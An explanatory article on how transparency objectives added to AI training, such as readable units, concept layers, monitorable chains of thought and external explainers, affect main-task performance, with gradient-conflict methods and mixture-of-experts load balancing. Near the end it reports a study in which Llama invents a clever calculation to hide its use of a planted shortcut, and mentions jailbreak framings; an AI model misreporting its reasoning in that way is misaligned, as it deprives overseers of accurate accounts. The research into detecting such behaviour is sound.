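# When auxiliary objectives for transparency help or hurt a model's main task

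## Transparency objectives and how their cost is measured

A transparency objective is a goal added to an AI model's training to make the model easier for people to understand. Ordinary training adjusts a neural network's parameters, a very large collection of numbers, until the network does its task well, but nobody chooses what role each parameter plays. Most research on understanding such networks starts with a finished model and uses tools to probe it. A developer who uses a transparency objective instead trains the model for both the task and some property that a person can read.

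Many people expect a transparency objective to hurt a model's performance on its main task. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often treat interpretability as "a tax on capability", and they dispute this view. Judging who is right about a given method requires knowing how the transparency objective enters training and what to compare the resulting model with.

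### Losses, gradients and training steps

Training needs a single number that measures how badly a model is doing. That number is the loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. Its usual loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next:

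$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions, $x^i$ is the token at position $i$, $x^{<i}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters. Assigning the right token a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, while assigning it a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, use a toy case with one parameter and the loss $(\theta-10)^2$. At $\theta = 0$ the loss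 is 100 and the gradient is −20. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes $\theta$ to 2 and reduces the loss to 64. Further steps bring $\theta$ closer to 10, where the loss is zero. Training a language model works the same way with billions of parameters, except that each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small batch of examples.

### Adding a second loss

The simplest way to train for two things is to add two losses together. Du and colleagues write the general form as

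$$L = L_{\text{main}}(\theta, \phi_{\text{main}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(\theta, \phi_{\text{aux}})$$

The main loss $L_{\text{main}}$ measures how well the model does its main task. The auxiliary loss $L_{\text{aux}}$ measures something else, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. When $\lambda = 0$, the model is trained on the main loss alone, as in ordinary training.

Each of the two $\phi$ terms is a set of parameters that belongs to only one loss. In *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025), for example, one network turns data about people's travel into an internal summary, and four small output networks, called heads, use the summary to predict age, gender, income and number of children. Each head learns from its own loss, while the first network receives gradients from all four. The first network's parameters are the shared parameters, $\theta$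 in the formula, and an auxiliary loss can affect the main task during joint training only through them.

In the travel study, all four predictions count equally. Du and colleagues value an auxiliary loss only if it helps the main task. Transparency objectives fall between the two. Developers want transparency for its own sake and would accept somewhat worse performance on the main task to get it, so the question is how much worse the performance becomes.

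In a toy example, Du and colleagues pair a main loss of $(\theta-10)^2$ with an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. If the auxiliary loss has weight $\lambda$, the weighted sum is lowest at $\theta = 10/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\theta$ is about 9.1 and the main loss is 0.83. With $\lambda = 1$, $\theta$ is 5 and the main loss is 25. Any positive weight raises the main loss here, because the two losses share a single parameter and have different minima. A network with billions of parameters may have room for both aims, but we can't determine that from this formula.

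### What the objectives act on

Researchers have applied transparency objectives to single units, a layer of named concepts, the chain of thought, and a separate report that the model produces about itself. Some of these objectives are loss terms, and others are rewards or extra training stages, but in each case the question is how much the objective reduces performance on the main task.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) confines a network's units, the internal values it computes from each input, to the range from 0 to 1. The training objective adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum v(1-v)$ to the language-model loss, where $v$ is the value of a unit. The product $v(1-v)$ is largest at one half and zero at both ends, so training pushes each unit toward a clear "absent" or "present". Nobody has to decide in advance what a unit should detect, and a person can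 try to work it out afterward by looking at which inputs switch the unit on.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs insert a layer between the body of a language model and its output. Many positions in this layer each represent a named concept, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and the model's prediction is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder. One auxiliary loss compares the active concepts with labels that mark which concepts occur in a passage. Two more, each with its own weight, train a larger set of unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss and discourage overlap between the two sets. The design is based on the concept bottleneck models of 2020, which predicted their answers only from labelled concepts.

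The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It is in ordinary language, but training normally shapes it only to produce a good answer, so it can leave out what an overseer would want to know. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict what the model does from its reasoning or other evidence. To increase it, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a later training stage with a reward, which works like a loss with the sign reversed. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. A chain earns more reward if its answer is much more probable after that chain than on average across all the chains for the prompt.

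The plainest case of training a model to report separately on its answers is *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Half of the first answers are wrong, and the model is trained on them as well as on the honest replies. This deliberately lowers the model's accuracy on the training questions so that it has errors to admit.

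Other methods train separate weights to do the reporting. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a small set of add-on weights that makes a model describe behaviors it learned in fine-tuning. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, keep the model under study fixed and fine-tune an explainer, sometimes a copy of the same model, to describe the fixed model's internal features in plain words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also uses an add-on for reporting, which stays off while the main model works, and contrasts this with methods that train the weights used in normal operation and so might degrade them.

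### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance or resources that developers give up to make a system safer. The EA Forum's entry on the term cites Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) and Paul Christiano (2020), among others. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where an aligned system performs just as well as an unaligned one, to a maximal tax, where alignment destroys all performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the same site, addresses a possibility outside that range, that alignment improves performance.

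A definition by subtraction does have room for one:

$$\text{tax} = P_{\text{baseline}} - P_{\text{objective}}$$

$P$ is a score on which higher is better, so a positive tax means worse performance and a negative tax means better performance. (If the measure is a loss, where lower is better, the subtraction is reversed.) Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same difference for safety training in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, with the model before the safety stages as their baseline.

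The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. A matched baseline is a model trained without the transparency objective but with equal data, compute, parameters and tuning effort. The model before a safety stage doesn't quite qualify, because the later model has had extra training, which can change a score whatever its purpose. Oskin comes closer by training his legible and conventional models, which have 125 million parameters each, on the same text with the same optimizer and schedule. He ran each only once, though, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

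In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) compare models at nearly equal loss and measure the difference in training compute. Their network passes its internal values through a very wide layer in which only a few features are active at a time. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version on 20 billion tokens, then trained a conventional network until it reached nearly the same loss, which took 3 billion tokens. They estimate that their design needs 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar level of capability.

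### Costs outside the score

So a method can add no burden by one measure and a large one by another. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated three such measures in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: lost performance, the expense of development, and the delay before release. For transparency objectives, it is most useful to measure main-task performance, training compute, inference compute (what it takes to run the finished model) and labels separately.

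An auxiliary objective can increase training compute without changing inference compute. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) counts the operations for extra heads that developers discard after training. These heads serve a different purpose from transparency, but the same calculation applies to any head that predicts tokens. The vocabulary projection alone adds 16.0% per head to the training compute of a model with 125 million parameters, and 7.1% at 400 million. The share falls because the vocabulary stays the same size while the rest of the model grows.

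The concept layer of Madsen and colleagues, by contrast, stays in the model, where it makes up 4% of the parameters in the 8-billion-parameter version. Rewards for better reasoning can also increase the compute needed to use a model, since fuller chains of thought are often longer and every token takes compute. Anwar and colleagues therefore track the length of the reasoning separately from its monitorability.

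Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra inference compute needed to recover it. If a model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match its baseline, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, though Leike gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as extra. This measure helps in deciding whether a method is practical. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

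Labeling requirements vary the most, and benchmark scores don't reflect them. Oskin's penalty and the reward of Anwar and colleagues need no labels. Madsen and colleagues had to build an automatic annotator and run it over about 11 billion passages, some 1.5 trillion tokens, before their model could learn from named concepts.

### Worse, unchanged or better

Compared with its matched baseline, a model with a transparency objective sometimes does worse at the main task, sometimes about the same, and sometimes better. The same method can produce more than one of these results.

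The measured cost of a transparency objective depends partly on its weight $\lambda$, so a result for a single value of $\lambda$ gives only one point on a curve. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) trains a network to predict the course of a blood cancer and penalizes it for departing from a simpler model that doctors can interpret. As the weight on the penalty increases, the penalty term falls steadily and the main loss rises slowly. Predictive scores nonetheless stay comparable to those of the unpenalized network, and in some cases are slightly better.

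The test matters too, since a tax is always a tax on some particular capability. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives scores for two models with an add-on that applies alignment in an adjustable amount. The aim there is helpful, honest and harmless answers and not transparency, but it is a clear case of one intervention with several taxes. Subtracting the scores at strength 2 from those at strength 0 gives the tax in percentage points:

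| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | −6.8 | −4.7 |

The accompanying text describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost almost 17 points on school mathematics, which is hard to call slight. Testing only truthfulness would have shown a gain for both models.

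The effect on the main task can also depend on model size. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, looked for "taxes/bonuses" by testing models with and without a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. They concluded that the prompt may confuse smaller models but does little to larger ones. On Lambada, a test where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, they found a small tax that hardly varied with size, and changing the format of the questions moved the score much more than the prompt did.

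Du and colleagues propose auxiliary losses as a remedy for networks that need too many examples, which suggests that any benefit should be largest when main-task examples are scarce. They also warn that an auxiliary task may help early in training and hurt later, in which case no constant $\lambda$ is right for the whole of training.

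## How an added loss interferes with the main task

A short calculation shows how much an auxiliary loss helps or harms the main task through their shared parameters in one small training step.

### The effect of one step

Let $g_{\text{main}}$ and $g_{\text{aux}}$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters. A joint step moves those parameters by $-\eta(g_{\text{main}} + \lambda g_{\text{aux}})$. Over a short distance, a loss changes by roughly the dot product of its gradient and the movement (multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry, then add up the results). So the main loss changes by

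$$\Delta L_{\text{main}} \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_{\text{main}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{aux}}\right)$$

The first term, the squared length of the main gradient, is the progress ordinary training would make in the same step. The second term depends on the angle between the gradients, because their dot product equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of that angle. Below 90 degrees, the cosine is positive, so the auxiliary loss speeds up the main task. At 90 degrees, the auxiliary loss has no first-order effect. Above 90 degrees, it slows the main task, and it reverses progress once $-\lambda\, g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{aux}}$ exceeds $\lVert g_{\text{main}}\rVert^2$.

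The main gradient shrinks as the main loss nears a minimum. An auxiliary gradient that keeps the same size and the same angle to the main gradient can therefore slow progress on the main task slightly early in training and reverse it later, even if the auxiliary loss's weight $\lambda$ doesn't change.

The toy example of Du and colleagues, with main loss $(\theta-10)^2$ and auxiliary loss $\theta^2$, shows all of this at different values of $\theta$. Here is one step from each of three starting points, with $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1:

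| Starting $\theta$ | Main gradient | Auxiliary gradient | Main loss before | After a main-only step | After a joint step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −60 | −40 | 900 | 576 | 400 |
| 2 | −16 | 4 | 64 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| 8 | −4 | 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 10.2 |

When $\theta = -20$, both losses move $\theta$ to the right, so the auxiliary loss helps the main task. When $\theta = 2$, the auxiliary loss slows progress on the main task, and when $\theta = 8$, it increases the main loss.

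### Where joint training settles

Joint training comes to rest where the combined gradient on the shared parameters is zero, which means

$$g_{\text{main}} = -\lambda\, g_{\text{aux}}$$

Where training on the combined loss settles, either both gradients are zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. In the toy example with $\lambda = 1$, training settles at $\theta = 5$, where the gradients are −10 and 10.

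Opposed gradients at the end of joint training are therefore not evidence of serious harm. They occur whenever the two losses have no shared stationary point nearby, whether the main loss has risen a little or a lot. In the toy example, the auxiliary loss raises the main loss by $100\lambda^2/(1+\lambda)^2$, which is roughly proportional to $\lambda^2$ when the weight $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the main loss is only about 0.01, while the auxiliary loss has dropped from 100 to 98. Near any minimum where the main loss curves upward in every direction, the first small improvement in the auxiliary loss likewise barely raises the main loss, and each further improvement of the same size raises it more.

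Both gradients can reach zero at the same point if the model has enough capacity for both objectives. Suppose the toy model has a second parameter and the auxiliary loss becomes $(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$, while the main loss is still $(\theta_1-10)^2$. At $\theta_1 = 2$, $\theta_2 = 0$, the gradients are $(-16, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$. Their dot product is −64, so they conflict. This conflict adds some training steps, but for any positive $\lambda$, joint training still ends at $\theta_1 = 10$, $\theta_2 = -10$, where both losses are zero.

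### Ignoring the auxiliary gradient when it conflicts

Du and colleagues use the sign of the dot product to decide when to apply the auxiliary gradient. At each step, they compute the cosine between the two gradients on the shared parameters. If the cosine is zero or positive, they add the auxiliary gradient to the main one. If it is negative, they update the shared parameters with the main gradient alone. A variant scales the auxiliary gradient by the cosine, but most of their experiments use the on/off version because a small batch of examples gives a more reliable estimate of the cosine's sign than of its size. In the one-parameter toy example, training that starts at −20 would use both gradients until $\theta$ passes zero, then only the main gradient until $\theta$ reaches 10.

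They tested the rule on pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The main task was to tell one class from everything else, and the auxiliary task was to do the same for a second class. The two tasks shared all of the network's convolutional layers, which extract the visual features. Some pairs were near, such as trimaran and catamaran or Siberian husky and malamute, and others were far apart, such as traffic light and rock python. The cosine was higher for the near pairs and mostly negative for the far ones.

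For the near pairs, the auxiliary task helped early in training, and all the training methods ended at similar accuracy. For the far pairs, plain joint training did worse than training on the main task alone throughout training. The rule for blocking harmful gradients eventually recovered the single-task accuracy, but it only began to block them at around step 15,000.

Du and colleagues also prove that the rule can't stop the main task from converging, given a small enough learning rate. Every update that the rule allows has a positive dot product with the main gradient, unless the main gradient is zero. So the main loss keeps falling until its gradient reaches zero. The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens or how good the resulting solution is. Du and colleagues construct a case where, under the rule, the auxiliary loss moves the parameters into a flat region of the main loss, where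 training continues very slowly.

The proof also assumes exact gradients, but real ones are noisy, and the noise can cause the rule to let through harmful updates or block helpful ones. On rotated handwritten digits, with upright digits as the main task and digits turned by 135 degrees as the auxiliary one, the error was 2.11% for the main task alone, 2.50% with joint training and 2.37% with the rule, so the rule removed only a third of the added error. In a small navigation game, Du and colleagues used imitation of a teacher as the auxiliary task and made the teacher perfect for that game. Simply adding the two losses did better than the rule, because noise repeatedly caused the rule to filter out useful teacher guidance.

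Even when measured perfectly, the cosine between the two gradients describes only the current step. A step that raises the main loss now may move the parameters out of a poor minimum and toward a better one. Du and colleagues note that regularization, the standard remedy for overfitting, works by opposing the main gradient, because at some point it has to stop the model from lowering its training loss further by memorizing examples. They did not see local conflict lead to better results in their experiments, and they suspect that very large networks rarely need to move against the main gradient to reach a better minimum, but they leave the question open. A high cosine doesn't guarantee a benefit either, because adding a gradient that points in exactly the same direction as the main one only amounts to raising the learning rate.

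Transparency objectives raise a further difficulty because developers want the transparency itself. If a rule ignores the auxiliary objective whenever it conflicts with the main task, the model becomes only as transparent as it can without such a conflict. In the toy example, the auxiliary loss under this rule ends at 100, the same as if the model had been trained without it.

### Removing only the conflicting part

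Leaving out a whole gradient also throws away the parts of it that did no harm. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, cut more finely. Their method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When the cosine is negative, it replaces each gradient with its projection onto the plane perpendicular to the other. For the auxiliary gradient this means

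$$g_{\text{aux}} \leftarrow g_{\text{aux}} - \frac{g_{\text{aux}}\cdot g_{\text{main}}}{\lVert g_{\text{main}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{main}}$$

When the main and auxiliary gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the component that opposes the other, then adds the two results. The projected auxiliary gradient has no first-order effect on the main loss. But projecting the main gradient multiplies its first-order progress on that loss by $\sin^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the original gradients. At 120 degrees, a PCGrad step therefore makes three quarters of the first-order progress that the main gradient would have made alone.

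That symmetry suits a model whose tasks all matter equally. In *Mitigate Domain Shift by Primary-Auxiliary Objectives Association for Generalizing Person ReID*, Li and Gong (2023) project only the auxiliary gradient. Their main task is to recognize the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. The auxiliary task is to mark which pixels belong to the pedestrian, using another model's labels, which are sometimes wrong. Wrong labels pull the shared features away from the pedestrian, so Li and Gong leave the main gradient unchanged.

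Yu and colleagues attribute the harm to a combination they call the "tragic triad": conflicting gradients, a large difference in their lengths, and high curvature. They don't think conflict is harmful on its own, since the sum of two gradients is still the right direction for lowering the sum of two losses. High curvature means the slope changes a lot within a single step, so the first-order formula becomes inaccurate. The step then improves the task with the larger gradient less than expected and harms the other more than expected.

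They prove that when all three conditions are strong enough and the learning rate is large enough, one PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as an ordinary step. They also prove that with two convex (bowl-shaped) losses, PCGrad converges either to the joint minimum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. The second outcome is a weakness in the one-parameter toy example, where the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere between 0 and 10. If PCGrad starts at $\theta = 2$, it never moves, because both projections are zero. Yu and colleagues reply that noise makes exact opposition unlikely in a real network. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that with several tasks, PCGrad works well only if it projects the gradients in random order, which suggests that the part it removes isn't always the harmful part.

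In *Auxiliary Task Update Decomposition*, Dery, Dauphin and Grangier (2021) compute a main-task gradient for each example in a batch and find the few directions that account for most of the variation among these gradients. They then split the auxiliary gradient into three parts and weight each separately. One part agrees with the main gradient along those directions, one disagrees, and the remainder lies outside them and has little or no first-order effect on the main loss. PCGrad corresponds to the special case with a single direction and a weight of zero on the part that disagrees. Dery and colleagues also try a negative weight on that part, which reverses it so that it helps the main task.

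Dery and colleagues' most telling result comes from a task with very little data. The network had to tell cats from dogs after seeing 50 pictures of each, with eight other classes of picture as the auxiliary task. Training on the main task alone reached 53.6% accuracy, PCGrad 64.2%, ordinary joint training 65.3% and their method 67.1%, each with a standard deviation of more than a point. Their method did best when it kept only the supposedly neutral part of the auxiliary gradient. They suggest that this part taught the network features that became useful later, while dropping the rest reduced overfitting to the 100 pictures. If so, the most useful part of the auxiliary gradient was one that should have no effect on the main task according to the first-order formula.

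### Well-tuned fixed weights

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. In 2022, two groups found that PCGrad and similar methods had no consistent advantage over simpler training.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialized multi-task methods with a simple baseline, an unweighted sum of the losses with standard regularization. None of the specialized methods consistently beat the baseline on three sets of image tasks or on a robotics benchmark. Some ran much more slowly because they need a separate gradient for every task. One of these, PCGrad, was about 35 times slower than summing the losses on a problem with 40 facial attributes. On 50 robot tasks, PCGrad took more than a week, while summing the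 losses took about 15 hours.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods act as regularizers. When they removed the other regularization, training on the sum of the losses quickly drove every task's training loss toward its minimum, so conflicting gradients were not preventing the losses from falling. The specialized methods overfitted later than the sum did, much as if they had included a penalty on large parameters. Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing the weights of the losses from step to step, so it does indirectly what a developer could attempt by choosing $\lambda$.

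In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained small models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied French's share of the training data from 10% to 90%, which has the same effect as varying the weight on its loss. The results formed a curve along which better French meant worse Chinese. PCGrad and the other specialized methods matched points on this curve but never improved on it.

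When Romanian replaced Chinese, the training losses still showed a trade-off between the two languages, although Romanian had about 610,000 training examples and French had 41 million. On test data the trade-off disappeared, and one fixed weighting was best for both languages. So a conflict in the training loss does not necessarily appear on unseen examples.

Xin and colleagues think that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains in earlier papers. In their translation models, changing which three learning rates they tried affected the outcome six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Studies of transparency objectives are open to the same problem, because running each model several times doesn't correct for a learning rate that happens to suit only one of them.

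These studies evaluate a model on all its tasks, and neither covers language model pretraining. Dery and colleagues cared about only one task, and their small gains may well be real where data are scarce. But anyone who proposes a more sophisticated way of combining a transparency objective with the main loss should first show that it beats a careful search over $\lambda$.

### Load balancing in large language models

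Recent work on language models has tested an added loss on a much larger scale. This loss keeps hardware busy and has nothing to do with transparency, but it acts on shared parameters during pretraining, and several groups have measured the effect of changing its weight.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Without any correction, the router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which these experts get more training, so the router picks them even more often, while the others remain undertrained.

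The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that goes back, in a somewhat different form, to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). A common version is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and an even load, the loss is 1. If one expert gets 70% of the tokens and of the probability while the others get 10% each, it is 2.08. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this conflicts with the main task: the model may need to use its experts unevenly, while the hardware works best with an even load.

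Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried auxiliary loss weights of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Small weights left the load badly uneven, and large ones noticeably worsened the model's predictions. Their method drops the auxiliary loss and gives each expert a bias, a number added to the router's score when it chooses experts. After each batch, they change each bias by a fixed amount, usually 0.001, lowering it if the expert received more tokens than average and raising it otherwise. The bias affects which experts process a token, but not how much each chosen expert contributes to the output. Balancing therefore adds nothing to the gradient, and the second term in the first-order formula disappears.

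They compared this with an auxiliary loss of weight 0.001, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, as the measure:

| Model | Method | Perplexity | Excess load on the busiest expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion parameters | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion parameters | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

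The bias is better on both measures, but the difference in perplexity is only about 0.6%. We can't attribute all of that difference to interference, because the models with the bias were also much better balanced, and training the experts evenly may help by itself. At a sensible weight, then, the auxiliary loss did little harm to the main task.

A much larger set of experiments supports that reading. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, report more than 2,000 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6.6 billion parameters. They tried balancing weights of 0.0001 and 0.01, each with and without the bias. These choices mattered little compared with the number and size of the experts, and with up to 128 experts no setting clearly won. (The main text and a figure caption disagree about which setting was worst, so only the broad pattern is safe to rely on.)

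With more experts than that, the bias made models worse. Li and colleagues suspect that a fixed adjustment of 0.001 is too coarse when there are hundreds of experts. Taking an objective out of the loss removes its gradient, but its replacement still affects how the model learns. DeepSeek, where Wang and colleagues developed the bias, used it in its V3 model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek found that the bias alone was not enough and got the best results by combining it with a weaker auxiliary loss.

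How an added loss is computed can matter more than its weight. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that training software usually computes the balancing loss on micro-batches, the small groups of text that each processor handles at one time. A micro-batch may hold only a few passages, and if they are all computer code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts, so none can specialize in it. Qiu and colleagues computed the balance over the whole batch instead, so that an expert could take most of the code as long as other experts took most of something else. In models of up to 42.8 billion parameters, this improved both perplexity and performance on downstream tasks. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models that balance over the whole batch.

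Much of the harm in this case came from a requirement that was stricter than necessary. Using the experts evenly across all the training text is enough to keep every expert in training, and also requiring even use within each passage adds little except a conflict with the main task. A transparency objective could cause the same problem, for instance by requiring every unit to be readable on every token when a person only needs to read some of them.

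An auxiliary loss weight that works well in one model also may not work well in another. For this reason, *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), which studies how to reuse training settings from small models in larger ones, uses the bias instead of an auxiliary loss. The gradients of the main and auxiliary losses would have to stay on the same scale in every group of parameters as the model grows, which requires extra assumptions. Even if a transparency objective does not hurt a small model's main task at $\lambda = 0.1$, a large model may therefore need a new search for $\lambda$.

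### Competition for capacity

An added loss can also hurt the main task when the gradients show no conflict, because the model is too small for both tasks. For example, a network might have to pass all its information about an input through a single unit. The input consists of two independent numbers, $x$ and $y$, each with a variance of 1. The main task is to recover $x$ and the auxiliary task is to recover $y$. The unit computes $w_x x + w_y y$, and each task's prediction is this value multiplied by that task's own output weight.

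When $w_x$ and $w_y$ are both zero, the main gradient acts only on $w_x$ and the auxiliary gradient only on $w_y$. Their dot product is zero, so every method that looks for conflict would let both through. But as both weights grow, the unit carries a mixture from which neither number can be recovered exactly. With the best possible output weights, the average squared errors are

$$L_{\text{main}} = \frac{w_y^2}{w_x^2 + w_y^2}, \qquad L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{w_x^2}{w_x^2 + w_y^2}$$

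With only one unit, the main and auxiliary losses always add up to 1, so any improvement on the auxiliary task makes the main task worse by the same amount, however the gradients are combined. Adding a second unit would bring both losses to zero.

Readable units can take up capacity in a similar way. A unit that can only be 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information about the input, while a unit with many distinguishable values can carry more. A penalty like Oskin's, which pushes every unit toward 0 or 1, may therefore leave less capacity for the main task even if its gradient rarely opposes the main task's gradient. The effect depends on how much spare capacity the network had.

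Xin and colleagues attribute the trade-off between their languages to competition for capacity. They deliberately chose a small translation model to make interference worse. When they made it two, three and four times as deep, increasing it from 120 million to as many as 187 million parameters, the whole trade-off curve shifted, so a larger model could do better on both languages at once. The largest model trained about as fast as the small one did when it used methods that need a separate gradient for each task. This is some evidence that developers with extra compute for reducing interference should use it on a larger model.

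Improvement in both languages as a translation model grows is weaker evidence that interference shrinks. Larger models usually translate better anyway, so both languages could improve while the gap between a joint model and one trained on a single language stayed the same. Testing whether interference shrinks would require training a matched baseline at every size and comparing the gaps. A larger model also does not help much if the auxiliary objective applies to all of it, as a penalty on every unit does. Spare capacity reduces the competition only when the main task can use it freely. The surest way to arrange that is to give the auxiliary loss its own parameters or to block its gradient before it reaches the shared ones.

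## How a transparency objective can leave the main task unchanged

A transparency objective can leave main-task performance unchanged for two reasons. Either its gradient never reaches the parameters used for the main task, or it does reach them and training still finds a more transparent solution that performs the main task just as well. A developer can guarantee the first in advance, but the second depends on the task, the architecture and the training method.

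### Keeping the gradient out

The simplest way to separate the objectives is to finish training the model, freeze it, and train a second network to explain it. The second network reads the first one's activations, the internal values it computes from an input, and the auxiliary loss changes only the second network. A stopped gradient does the same job if both networks train at once:

$$L = L_{\text{main}}(\theta, \phi_{\text{main}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(\text{sg}[h_\theta(x)], \phi_{\text{aux}})$$

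Here $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations on input $x$. The operator sg passes them forward unchanged but treats them as constants when the software computes gradients. The auxiliary gradient on $\theta$ is then exactly zero, so $\theta$ follows the path it would have followed anyway, whatever the value of $\lambda$. (One leak is possible. Training software often caps the total length of the gradient, and if it counts both networks together, a large auxiliary gradient shrinks the main one.)

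### Predictive Concept Decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built an explainer of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Meta. They trained an encoder and a decoder without changing Llama itself.

For each token, the encoder scores Llama's 4,096 activations at layer 15 against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts. It keeps the 16 highest scores, sets the rest to zero, and turns the result back into 4,096 numbers. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable add-on, receives these numbers followed by a question in plain English, and writes an answer. Because the encoder never receives the question, the concepts it picks have to be useful for many questions. A person can trace the decoder's answer to a short list of concepts and inspect them, since the decoder has no access to the original activations.

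The first stage of training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and split each into three equal segments. Llama reads the first two, the encoder reads Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder has to predict the third:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p_D\left(s^t \mid s^{<t}, E(a)\right)$$

Here $s^t$ is a token of the third segment, $a$ is the set of activations and $E(a)$ is what the encoder passes on. The decoder doesn't receive the first two segments as text, so it gets information about them only through the concepts.

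Nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use in a run of 72 million tokens. Huang and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that moves unused concepts toward the current activations, which kept over 90% of the concepts in use. In a second stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama infers about a user, such as marital status.

They then tested the decoder on behavior that Llama doesn't report reliably. They asked Llama for prime numbers far down the list, such as the 9,950th, and put the answer in the prompt as a secret shortcut. When they asked afterward whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut far more often than Llama did, and it did best when they removed the 16-concept limit at test time. They also tested the decoder on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving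 harmful instructions. When the prompt presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful act in 50% of cases, while every other method recognized it in less than 30%. On a jailbreak with three interleaved speakers, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

So the concept limit makes the explanation worse but leaves Llama's predictions unchanged. When the concept layer is inside the model, like that of Madsen and colleagues, lost information can worsen the model's own predictions.

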